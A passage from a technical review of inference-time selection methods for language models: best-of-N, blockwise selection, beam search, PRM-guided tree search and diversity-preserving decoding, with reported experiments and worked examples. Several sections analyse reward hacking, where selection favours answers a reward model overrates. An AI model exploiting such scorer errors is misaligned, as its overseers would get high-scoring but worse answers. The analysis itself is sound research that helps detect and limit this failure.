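CARDS assumes that a high-scoring segment usually leads to a high-scoring answer, and Li and colleagues report a strong correlation between the two. In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) followed the same segmentation procedure and found almost no correlation a third of the way through an answer. The results may differ because the two groups compared different things. Li and colleagues used a dataset of many prompts, and some prompts may get higher scores throughout, which would raise the correlation without helping to choose between two continuations of the same prefix. Qiu and colleagues compared many answers to the same prompt, which is closer to what selection requires, but they tested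 only one prompt.

Rashid and colleagues measured output diversity directly, which is rare. They generated ten answers to each prompt and compared every pair using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. A score of 1 means the texts are identical.

| Method | Overlap, summaries | Overlap, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FaRMA | 0.21 | 0.24 |
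| Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| CARDS | 0.49 | 0.86 |

On dialogue, CARDS gave nearly the same answer in all ten runs. FaRMA's answers were about as varied as the base model's, so guidance from a reward model doesn't have to narrow the output. In tests by Li and colleagues, however, CARDS had the highest diversity score of nine methods on Mistral-7B, at 0.846. That score uses the measure from ARGS, which captures repetition within a single answer, so it can be high even when different runs give nearly the same answer.

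The ROUGE-L results don't show why CARDS reduces output diversity so much. Rashid and colleagues set its target reward to the average reward of a fine-tuned model. With a lower target, CARDS would presumably have accepted more kinds of segment.

### Block length as a control

Block length sets how often a method commits. If a block is as long as the whole answer, blockwise selection is ordinary best-of-K. Shorter blocks mean more selections, each based on less text. Mudgal and colleagues extend the best-of-N bound on KL divergence to an answer of L tokens:

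KL ≤ (log K − (K−1)/K) · ⌈L/M⌉

where ⌈L/M⌉ is the number of blocks, rounded up. For a 128-token answer with K = 4, the bound is 0.64 with a single block, 2.55 with four blocks of 32 tokens and 5.09 with eight blocks of 16. The last figure is higher than the bound for best-of-256, which is 4.55. The same formula helps to explain the match between K = 6 and best-of-50, because each block adds up to 0.96 at K = 6, and three blocks come to about the 2.93 that best-of-50 allows.

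Selecting among short blocks can give high reward with few candidates. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) found that block selection with K = 4 and 16-token blocks beat best-of-16 on whole 256-token answers, measured by the lowest of several rewards. However, Mudgal and colleagues found that, for sizes up to 32 tokens, shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate at the same KL divergence. These results are compatible if selecting among short blocks gains more reward per candidate but moves the output distribution further from the base model to get it.

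A simple example shows why higher reward comes with less diversity. Suppose an answer has four blocks, and the base model independently writes the highest-scoring kind of text in each block 10% of the time. Best-of-30 has only a 0.3% chance of drawing an answer with that kind of text in all four blocks. Choosing the best of 30 candidates for each block produces such an answer 84% of the time, for the same number of generated tokens. This is the same advantage as in the earlier ten-step example, but it also means 84% of runs return the same kind of answer.

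### Varying the number of candidates

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) changes the number of candidates from block to block. For most tasks, an answer has up to four blocks of 32 tokens. One schedule draws 64 candidates for the first block, then 32, 16 and 8, and keeps the highest-scoring candidate each time. This adds up to 120 blocks, the same amount of text as 30 complete answers, so best-of-30 is the baseline at equal compute. A uniform schedule draws 30 candidates for every block, and a growth schedule draws 8, then 16, 32 and 64.

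The argument for a decaying schedule is that scores vary most at the start. On 50 prompts, the score variance among candidates fell by 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth. But early scores are also the least reliable, and the largest selection, the best of 64, depends on them. The correlation between partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third.

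GPT-4.1 judged each method's answers against unsteered answers from the same base model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, averaged over eight models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The decay and growth columns also average over exponential, linear and quadratic versions of each schedule.

| Task | Best-of-30 | Growth | Uniform | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless dialogue (HH-RLHF) | 70.5 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 76.9 |
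| Harmful questions (HarmfulQA) | 79.1 | 83.3 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Positive film reviews (IMDb) | 80.8 | 80.2 | 84.7 | 86.1 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.1 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.4 |

Most of the advantage over best-of-30 comes from block selection itself. The uniform schedule gains 4 to 8 points, and decay adds only another 1 or 2. The exponential version does better on mathematics, where it averages 67.9.

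The mathematics figures are win rates decided by a judge, not accuracies. The judge had to choose a winner even when both answers were right or both were wrong, and its instructions strongly favoured longer, more detailed explanations. For three of the eight models, the unsteered answers won more often than the steered ones under every method.

Methods that use equal compute can also move different distances from the base model. Adding up the bounds for each block gives a maximum KL divergence of 8.7 for the exponential decay schedule and 9.7 for the uniform one, compared with 2.4 for best-of-30. Some of the extra wins may therefore come from moving further from the base model, which best-of-N could also do with a larger N and more compute.

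Quamar and colleagues report distinct-2, the share of word pairs that are unique, for one model, DeepSeek-7B:

| Task | Base model | Best-of-30 | Growth | Uniform | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Block selection lowers distinct-2 slightly, and the choice of schedule hardly affects it. But distinct-2 doesn't measure whether choosing the best of 64 openings makes every run on a prompt begin the same way, which is the most likely drawback of a decaying schedule. Perplexity changed much more than distinct-2. On the harmlessness task, it fell from 34.8 with best-of-30 to 10.7 with the decaying schedule, so the text became far more predictable to another language model.

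### Beam search over steps

Blockwise selection carries one prefix forward, and beam search carries several. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) uses the common version for reasoning problems, with K candidates and b survivors:

1. Draw K first steps from the base model.
2. Score each resulting prefix with the reward model and keep the top b.
3. Draw K/b continuations of each survivor, which makes K candidates again.
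4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

With b = 1, this is blockwise selection. With b = K, each prefix gets one continuation and the method never drops anything, so it reduces to best-of-K.

TreeBoN (Qiu and colleagues) applies the same procedure to fixed-length blocks. By default, it divides the answer into four layers, starts with 128 candidates, keeps 32, and draws four continuations of each. It also uses a different scorer, based on a model fine-tuned on human preferences. For each token, the scorer divides the probability under this model by the probability under the model before that fine-tuning. It then adds up the logarithms of these ratios, giving later tokens less weight.

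Their experiments on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, help separate the effect of the tree from that of the scorer. GPT-4 compared each variant's answers with those from best-of-128, which used an ordinary reward model. The figures are win percentages, with standard errors of about 3 points.

| Method | Up to 192 tokens | Up to 384 tokens | Up to 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with the ordinary reward model | 50.5 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
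| Best-of-128 with the new scorer | 58.5 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| Tree with the new scorer | 63.6 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

Tree search does no better than best-of-N when it uses a reward model trained on finished answers. On short answers, the new scorer helps even without tree search, and an unweighted version of it reached 64.9% with best-of-128. The evidence for combining this scorer with tree search is clearest at 384 tokens. At 768 tokens, the advantage disappears with this scorer, although a second preference-tuned model kept it at 58%.

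Quamar and colleagues also tried a decaying beam width. On the HH-RLHF dialogue task, it raised the win rate across four models by 2 to 5 points compared with a constant width.

### How one prefix takes over the beam

Keeping several prefixes doesn't guarantee that they stay different. Suppose b = 4 and K = 16, and the four surviving prefixes, A to D, each produce four continuations with these scores:

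| Parent | Scores of its continuations |
|---|---|
| A | 0.83, 0.82, 0.81, 0.80 |
| B | 0.79, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66 |
| C | 0.77, 0.75, 0.70, 0.68 |
| D | 0.76, 0.72, 0.69, 0.61 |

The top four all come from A, so every candidate in the next round, and every answer the search can still return, starts with A's text. The beam width is still 4 and the pool size still 16, but only one of the four lines of reasoning remains. B's best continuation missed the cut by 0.01, which is probably well within the reward model's error. If A contains a mistake that only becomes visible two steps later, the search can no longer switch to B.

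*SPLICE* (2026), which searches for good prompts, calls this "beam collapse". *D5P4* (2026) describes the same problem in diffusion language models as "ancestral collapse". SPLICE favours candidates with different parents, but the paper notes that these parents may share a recent ancestor. Keeping lines of search apart for longer requires a stronger rule, such as requiring candidates to come from separate subtrees.

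Increasing K while b stays fixed makes it easier for one parent's descendants to fill all b places. Each parent has K/b continuations, so this can happen in a single round only if K is at least b². At b = 4, a pool of 8 or 12 always leaves at least two parents represented, and 16 is the smallest pool that lets one parent fill every place.

Beyond that threshold, a modest advantage can be enough for one parent to take every place. Suppose each continuation of A has a 30% chance of scoring above 0.80, and continuations of the other parents never do. A takes every place whenever at least four of its continuations pass 0.80. The chance of this is 0.8% with K = 16, 19% with K = 32 and 75% with K = 64. A larger K also gives the other parents more continuations, but none of them can outscore the continuations of A that pass 0.80.

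If all four parents are equally good and the scores are independent, one parent rarely produces all four survivors in a single round, with a chance of 0.2% at K = 16 and never more than 1.6%. Over many rounds, though, survivors come to share ancestors even when the scores are pure noise. In each round, two randomly chosen survivors have the same parent with probability (K/b − 1)/(K − 1), which is 20% for b = 4 and K = 16. After 20 rounds, the chance that they still have no common ancestor from those rounds is only about 1%. The surviving answers in a long beam search therefore normally share an early step, which is one reason beam search can do worse than repeated sampling.

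How much a larger K helps or hurts depends on the scorer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) kept b at 4 and tried pools of 16, 32 and 48 on two sets of mathematics problems. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels gave much worse results than the paper's own PRM, and its results varied more with pool size.

Narrowing to one ancestor can also be the right outcome. Qiu and colleagues illustrate TreeBoN with the question of whether unicorns were easily caught in medieval times. In the first layer, two openings scored well, and both explained that unicorns are mythical. All the high-scoring continuations shown in the next two layers descend from only one of them. The search lost little of value, because the low-scoring openings claimed that unicorns were easy to catch.

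A wider beam keeps alternatives for longer but may still lose them. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example with answers of H tokens in which beam search has, by the halfway point, discarded every prefix that starts with a particular first token, and it returns a suboptimal answer. This happens at any width up to 2^(H/2−1), which is 524,288 for a 40-token answer, even though the scores come from an exact value function for the tilted distribution.

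## Why a wider search can return worse answers

Every reward model makes errors, and the candidate with the highest score is often one whose score is too high. A larger pool offers better candidates, but also more chances of a large error. If the errors outweigh the gain from better candidates, the returned answer's score keeps rising as the pool grows while its true reward falls. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented it for best-of-N in 2023. A recent example is the fall in accuracy that Schweisthal and colleagues found on grade-school mathematics.

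### How selection inflates scores

Suppose ten answers are equally good, and a reward model scores each with an independent random error. The top-scoring answer's score is then about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, because that answer is the one with the most favorable error.

Dalal and colleagues apply this idea to a single selection in a beam search. The score of candidate i is

R_i = μ_i + ε_i

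where μ_i is its quality and ε_i is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. One of the n candidates is correct, and its quality exceeds that of the n − 1 wrong ones by Δ. The highest-scoring wrong candidate benefits from being the luckiest of many, and in a large pool its expected score is about

μ_wrong + σ·√(2·log(n − 1))

The correct candidate gets no such bonus, because there is only one of it. Dalal and colleagues expect search to help only while Δ is larger than the bonus. Solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

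n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

At Δ/σ = 1, n̂ is about 2.6, rising to 16 at Δ/σ = 2.33 and 91 at Δ/σ = 3. Dalal and colleagues use a pool equal to the square of the beam width, so these ratios correspond to maximum widths of 1, 4 and 9. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much larger pool, and they advise improving the scorer before widening the beam.

The formula errs on the side of caution. For 15 wrong candidates it puts the bonus at 2.33σ, but the exact figure is 1.74σ.

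### The MR-BEN experiment

Dalal and colleagues tested beam widths from 1 to 4 on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. At width 1, the model writes one answer, so there is nothing to choose between. They compared two scorers, a PRM called Math-Shepherd and the model's own perplexity, which favours text to which the model assigns high probability. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

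| Scorer | Model | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| PRM | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| PRM | Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Perplexity | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Perplexity | Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |

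With the PRM, all three models did best at width 4, gaining 3.4 to 8.9 points. With perplexity, Qwen's accuracy stayed flat and the other two models got worse. The standard errors run from 1.0 to 3.7 points, so the size of the declines is uncertain.

The experiment shows that a better scorer supports a wider search. It is a weaker test of the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred the largest useful width from the same results that the formula was supposed to predict. Accuracy with the PRM had not started to fall by width 4, so the largest useful width for the PRM is unknown.

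Dalal and colleagues examined individual selections for Mistral on high-school biology, where perplexity-guided search at width 4 scored 59.7%, against 63.0% for a single sample. On one question, the search rejected the correct branch because it scored 0.009 lower than the branch chosen. In 44.3% of 2,770 selections, the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart. Dalal and colleagues suggest checking these margins, and comparing width 2 with width 1 on a small set of problems, before running a wider search.

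They also collected 25 cases in which the single sample was right and the wider search was wrong. The wrong answer always had the higher score. But a wider search selects for high scores, so its answers would tend to score higher even if the scorer were not biased toward wrong ones.

### Why independent noise is not enough

The noise model explains why the benefit of search can run out, but not why search would do worse than a single sample.

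If Δ = 0 and the noise is independent and equal in size across candidates, all n candidates are interchangeable, and each has a 1/n chance of getting the highest score. Raising the correct candidate's quality improves its chance, so selection then beats a random pick from the pool, which is equivalent to a single sample.

The correct candidate still has a large advantage when the pool reaches n̂:

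| Δ/σ | Pool size (n̂, rounded) | Correct candidate scores highest | Random pick is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 63% | 33% |
| 2.33 | 16 | 70% | 6% |
| 3 | 91 | 69% | 1% |

Even far beyond n̂, choosing by reward still beats choosing at random. With Δ/σ = 1 and a pool of 64, the correct candidate wins 11% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random pick. Beam search tolerates scoring errors better, since the correct candidate only has to be among the survivors. At Δ/σ = 1, a beam that keeps four of 16 candidates retains the correct one 61% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice of four. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is conservative for this reason, and that a beam may keep helping beyond it.

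The model also has only one correct candidate, however large the pool becomes. In practice, a larger pool usually contains more correct candidates. Suppose half of the base model's answers are correct, and correct answers score 1 on average while wrong ones score 0. The table shows how often best-of-N returns a correct answer, first when the noise in all scores has a standard deviation of 1, and then when the noise on wrong answers is twice as large.

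| N | Equal noise | Wrong answers twice as noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 59% |
| 4 | 74% | 58% |
| 16 | 86% | 40% |
| 64 | 92% | 16% |

In the right-hand column, accuracy rises and then falls far below that of a single sample as the pool grows. The scorer still ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 67% of the time. But the search selects the highest-scoring answer, and in a large pool that answer is usually wrong because the scores of wrong answers are noisier. Accuracy on pairs, the usual measure of a reward model, therefore may not reveal the errors that matter most in a wide search.

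*Whether or Where?* (2026) finds the same pattern in simulations of best-of-N. With independent Gaussian errors, true reward did not start to fall at any N up to 512. When the size of the error varied between candidates, best-of-N could do worse than random selection. In one failing case, the scorer still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

Extreme errors can also cause a decline, even when errors follow the same distribution for right and wrong answers. Suppose 30% of answers are correct and Δ equals the scale of the noise. With Gaussian noise, accuracy approaches 100% as N grows. With Laplace noise, which produces more large errors, it levels off at 54%. With power-law noise, which produces even more huge errors, accuracy rises at first and then sinks back towards 30%, because an enormous score is almost no evidence of quality. In the simulations in *Whether or Where?*, the most heavy-tailed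 errors caused a downturn in every case, and Laplace errors never did.

Theoretical results also show that these tails matter. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if errors are independent of true reward and large errors are rare enough, selecting for ever higher scores raises the expected true reward without limit, provided true reward has no ceiling. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed, but shows that the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal when they follow a power law. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) bounds how fast best-of-N can raise the reward it selects on. If the chance of a reward above x falls roughly as exp(−x^θ), the bound grows as (log N)^(1/θ). For Gaussian rewards, θ is 2, which gives the same square-root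 growth as the bonus in the beam-search model.

A simpler cause is a reward model that consistently overrates a particular flaw. Suppose 1% of the base model's answers contain this flaw and score higher than every correct answer. The chance that a pool contains at least one of them is 4% with four answers, 47% with 64, and 92% with 256. Best-of-256 would therefore usually fail, even if the reward model judged the other 99% of answers perfectly.

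Perplexity probably has errors of this sort, because it favors predictable text and a wrong step can be very predictable. A systematic preference for such steps would explain the declines for Llama and Mistral, whereas independent noise would explain only Qwen's flat results.

### Search compared with repeated sampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with simply sampling many answers. The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, to solve problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set with problems graded from level 1 to 5. Their scorers were a process reward model (PRM) and a value model trained on whether final answers were correct.

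A search that keeps b prefixes draws eight continuations of each and ends with b finished answers. Yu and colleagues compared its coverage with that of b independent samples. The table shows the difference for DeepSeekMath in percentage points. A positive number means search did better.

| Scorer | Finished answers | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
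| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Search does better at every difficulty level when each method produces one answer, but worse at every level when each produces 32. With the value model, this deficit grows steadily with difficulty. It was larger still when the training data left out the level being tested, rising from 23.9 to 32.8 points at level 5.

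These comparisons match the methods by number of finished answers and don't count the text that search discards. Search draws eight continuations for each one it keeps, so it generates roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling. Matching the methods by compute instead would make search look worse at 32 answers and weaken its advantage at one answer.

Coverage suits repeated sampling. One correct answer among 32 is enough if a proof checker or a set of software tests can identify it. Someone who needs a single answer still has to choose from the independent samples, which may include many wrong answers that a reward model would overrate. Yu and colleagues did not study that choice.

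The coverage of search generally rose with the number of survivors, though more slowly than that of repeated sampling, so the figures in the table do not mean that search with 32 survivors is worse than search with one. In a different test, Yu and colleagues held the number of survivors at eight and increased the number of candidates. Coverage did not improve, and in some settings it fell, which comes closer to showing that width itself does harm.

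To find out where searches failed, they labeled a prefix as valid if at least one of four completions on GSM8K, or one of 16 on MATH, reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to selection if the pool contained valid prefixes at some step but the value model kept none of them, and to generation if the base model produced no valid prefix at some step. Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of failed searches, depending on the model and dataset.

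That share probably overstates the scorer's part. On a very hard problem, a completion from any of the 64 candidates might have only a 1% chance of being correct. With 16 completions per candidate, nine or ten candidates would still count as valid by luck, and a random choice of eight survivors would miss all of them about a quarter of the time. The analysis would count each such miss as a selection failure, even though the base model could rarely solve the problem.

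Another test by Yu and colleagues gives clearer evidence against the scorer. Instead of keeping the top eight candidates, they drew eight at random, weighting each by exp(score/temperature). At a temperature of 10, the share of selections that kept a valid prefix rose by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 when the test level was missing from the training data. The value model learned from labels of 0 and 1, so its scores should mostly lie in that range. At this temperature, scores in that range change the weights by at most about 10%, so the draw nearly ignores the scores.

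Independent errors of equal size cannot make the eight highest-scored candidates worse than eight drawn at random, so the value model must be overrating whole groups of wrong candidates. The gains from drawing at random are for single selections, though, and a search that chose at random at every step would have no guidance.

### Shared errors among similar candidates

The reward model probably makes similar errors on similar prefixes. If it overrates one wrong step, it will tend to overrate every rewording of that step, and the rewordings can fill the beam. If the errors were independent, each rewording would have to be overrated separately by chance.

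Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse both kinds of error. Assuming independent noise, they model when a prefix that can no longer reach the right answer outscores every prefix that still can. Drawing more continuations makes it more likely that a good one is available, but also adds bad ones that might score highly by luck. A weak base model increases the risk because it supplies fewer good prefixes and more bad ones. A beam of width w loses every good prefix only if at least w bad ones outscore them all, so widening the beam reduces the risk without removing it. The risk also recurs at each step, so if it is 5% per step, a search has only a 36% chance of still holding a good prefix after 20 steps.

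If the scorer makes similar errors on prefixes with similar embeddings, the worst possible total error is larger for a set of near-copies than for a varied set. Keeping varied prefixes therefore limits the effect of a mistake that the scorer makes repeatedly. A method based on this assumption selects prefixes by adding up their scores and subtracting a penalty for similarity. It improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average without retraining either model, and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

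### When a more varied pool makes scoring harder

A more varied candidate pool can lead to worse answers. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured how well reward models choose among answers that Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote to MATH problems. Best-of-N accuracy fell steadily as they raised the sampling temperature. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, stayed stable up to a temperature of about 0.9, as did the accuracy of majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. The pools still contained correct answers, so the extra errors came from the reward model's choice.

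A similar limit appeared in experiments with Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps returning to promising branches and occasionally explores neglected ones. Accuracy was highest with five branches at each point and fell when there were many more. Drawing more samples also stopped helping after about 30, even though coverage continued to rise.

Li and colleagues attribute these results to rare wrong answers. Reward models learn mostly from pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and unusual mistakes may lie outside that training data. For most questions, the wrong answer with the highest score appeared fewer than five times in the pool. Higher temperatures produced more of these rare mistakes.

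The frequency count is only suggestive, because if a model makes 40 mistakes and almost all are different, the highest-scoring one will be rare even if the scorer doesn't favor rare mistakes. A stronger test would compare the top-scoring mistakes with mistakes picked at random. The temperature results are more persuasive because voting on the same pools stayed accurate.

These results also seem to conflict with the earlier finding that varied prompts lower the error rate of best-of-N, but this may be because the two experiments create variety in different ways. A prompt that suggests another method can lead to a new correct approach, whereas a high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common throughout the answer, including in its arithmetic. The same measured increase in pool diversity could therefore help in one case and hurt in the other.

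Whether a reward model helps also depends on how hard the question is. Li and colleagues sorted questions by how often the base model solved them, and found that best-of-N did worse than voting on easy questions but better on hard ones. This makes sense because the most common answer to an easy question is usually correct, and when it is, a reward model can only match it or pick a wrong answer instead. On hard questions the most common answer is often wrong, so even an unreliable reward model may do better by picking a correct minority answer.

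CRISP adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer, so a rare answer needs an extremely high score to be selected. For example, an answer that appears once with a score of 0.9 loses to one that appears six times with an average score of 0.5. CRISP then starts the next round of sampling from the beginnings of high-scoring solutions, and it stops early if the pool contains very few distinct answers.

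With the same PRM, CRISP solved 76% of MATH problems using Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 61% for best-of-N and 73% for beam search. Using Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP solved 67%, best-of-N 62% and beam search 56%. Adding up scores does not explain most of the gain, since a baseline that weighted each vote by its score reached only 60% with Qwen and 62% with Llama. The restarts from promising prefixes probably matter more.

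### PRM-guided search over longer solutions

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested several searches on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a PRM from the same family. Best-of-8 solved 72.7% of problems on average, compared with 71.9% for beam search with four survivors, in its better version, and 71.2% for Monte Carlo tree search. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text.

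In a search that kept only one prefix, increasing the number of candidates from 6 to 20 barely changed accuracy, which went from 71.6% to 71.2%. At least one of eight independent samples was correct on 79.8% of problems, so better answers were available. The PRM was also less reliable early in a solution, when search depends on it most. Its scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier.

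These results seem to conflict with the gains on MR-BEN, where PRM-guided search clearly beat a single sample. Much of the difference is due to the baselines. Cinquin and colleagues compared search with best-of-8, which already uses the PRM to choose among finished answers, so search can be much better than one sample without improving on best-of-N.

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, which gives a search many more steps at which to go wrong. In *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that PRM-guided beam search did not consistently beat methods without a PRM on such chains. The expected quality of a step either peaked and then declined, or declined from the start. They therefore stopped the search when the PRM's recent scores, measured relative to their local average and spread, indicated that quality had peaked. This method beat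 both standard beam search and the methods without a PRM on several mathematics benchmarks. Guided searches over long reasoning may therefore need limits on depth as well as width.

### Whether best-of-N is optimal

Best-of-N avoids scoring unfinished text, but two theoretical papers, both co-written by Adam Block, reach different conclusions about how good it can be because they measure success differently.

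Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the expected true reward. They assume that the reward model has a mean squared error of ε² on the base model's own answers. Since best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by at most N, the mean squared error on the answers it returns can be up to N·ε². The typical error is then as large as √N·ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of a better policy by at most

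C/N + √N·ε

C measures how much the better policy differs from the base model. It is the average, over the better policy's answers, of how many times more likely each answer is under that policy than under the base model. As the pool grows, C/N shrinks because the pool is more likely to include good answers, while √N·ε grows because selection increasingly favors answers that the reward model overrates.

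With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1.03 at N = 10, which guarantees nothing. It improves to 0.20 at N = 100 but worsens to 0.33 at N = 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that the limitation is real and not just the result of a loose bound. On some problems, best-of-N loses an amount proportional to ε^(2/3) even with the best choice of N, whereas the best possible method loses an amount proportional to ε. When ε = 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046.

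InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-N, sets a cutoff score and accepts candidates with probability proportional to how far they exceed it. An extreme score therefore gets less extra weight than it would under best-of-N or the tilted distribution. Drawing more samples brings the output closer to the same target distribution, and the method's guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. On GSM8K, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy rose and then stayed level.

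Sriraman and Block instead measure the win rate, the chance that the selected answer beats a fresh one from the base model. They also measure the reward model's error differently, as the share of pairs it ranks wrongly. Using these two measures, they prove the optimality result mentioned earlier, which holds up to a logarithmic factor. They add that in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, a tuned best-of-N mostly did better than InferenceTimePessimism, either in answer quality or in the number of samples needed.

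The choice of measure matters because win rate ignores the margin of each win. Suppose 1% of the base model's answers are worth 100 points and the rest are worth at most 1. A method that always returns the best ordinary answer wins 99% of comparisons with the base model. A method that always returns an exceptional answer wins 99.5%, counting ties as half, but earns a hundred times the reward. The cases in which best-of-N does badly on expected reward depend on rare answers like these, which hardly affect the win rate.

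Win rate suits a chatbot that people judge by comparing pairs of answers, since nobody observes a true numerical reward. Expected reward is better if a rare answer could be exceptionally valuable or harmful. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, so the choice between them makes no difference, and a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal by both.

The need to tune N is a serious problem because, as Huang and colleagues point out, it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt. The guarantee for win rate also contains an error term of about N times the share of pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. The reward model in ARGS disagreed with human preferences in about a quarter of comparisons. At that error rate, the term reaches 1 at N = 4, so the guarantee gives no useful bound for larger pools, although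 best-of-N may still work well there.

Sriraman and Block agree that a large N leads to reward hacking. They propose drawing N answers and returning a random one from the top N/M, where M is a fixed number. With M = 16 and N = 64, the method picks one of the top four. Increasing N makes the cutoff more precise without making the selection stricter, so performance provably does not decay.

The change also preserves some output diversity. In the earlier example with four answers, M = 4 means drawing from the top quarter of the base model's outputs. As N grows, the method returns D 40% of the time and C 60% of the time, for an entropy of 0.67, while ordinary best-of-N returns D on every run. This lowers quality somewhat if the reward model is right, but if it has scored D too high, most runs avoid the error by returning C.

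## Keeping different lines of search alive: varied candidates, separate subtrees and particle filters

A search can keep an alternative only if some candidate contains it and the selection rule retains that candidate. Some methods make the candidates more varied. Others change the selection rule, either by dividing the beam into subtrees and selecting within each one separately, or by replacing the cutoff with a random draw.

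### Pushing candidates apart in meaning

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to vary candidates, but it works only up to a point. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024) used a temperature of 0.8 because at 1.0 the model began writing Chinese characters partway through solutions. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tried a temperature of 1.5 with 25 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter model. Coverage was 77.5% on BBH, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, and 71.2% on Minerva Math problems. The paper's own method, SemDiD, reached 85.6% and 86.1%.

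SemDiD writes several answers at once, each in its own group. The first group decodes greedily. Every other group runs a small beam search, extending its prefixes by around ten tokens at a time and scoring each extension on diversity and quality.

The diversity score has two parts. Each group has its own direction in the embedding space, perpendicular to the others, and an extension scores well if it moves the text away from the prompt in that direction. It loses points for similarity to the nearest other group. The direction counts most at the start, when all the openings have similar embeddings, and after ten steps only the similarity penalty counts.

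Quality is the base model's own probability for the text, corrected for the tendency of later tokens to be more predictable. SemDiD drops any extension whose quality falls below a floor set relative to the greedy group. It ranks the rest in proportion to

q·d / (q + d)

where q is the quality above the floor and d is the diversity score. An extension with 0.5 on both gets 0.25, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.09, so a very unusual extension can't make up for poor quality.

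With 25 answers, SemDiD improved coverage over the other decoding methods by 1.4% to 5.2%, depending on the task. Much of this gain seems to come from separating the groups. On GSM8K, ten answers from ten groups had 94.8% coverage, compared with 84.3% for ten answers from a single group.

These comparisons match the number of answers, but SemDiD generates roughly nine times as much text per answer as ordinary sampling because it keeps three prefixes per group and tries about three extensions of each. With the same compute, ordinary sampling could produce more than 200 answers to SemDiD's 25, and those might well have higher coverage. Shi and colleagues report that SemDiD uses three times the computation of an ordinary grouped beam search, with 25–35% more latency.

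The gains were also modest when a reward model chose one answer from the pool. That fits the earlier finding that reward models make more mistakes on varied pools.

### Training a model to give different answers

Reinforcement learning often leaves a model giving nearly the same answer every time. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, change the training itself to prevent this. Their method, VPO, applies when a reward has several components, such as one for each test that a program should pass. The model writes three answers in a row, so each can differ deliberately from the ones before it, and training rewards the whole set S:

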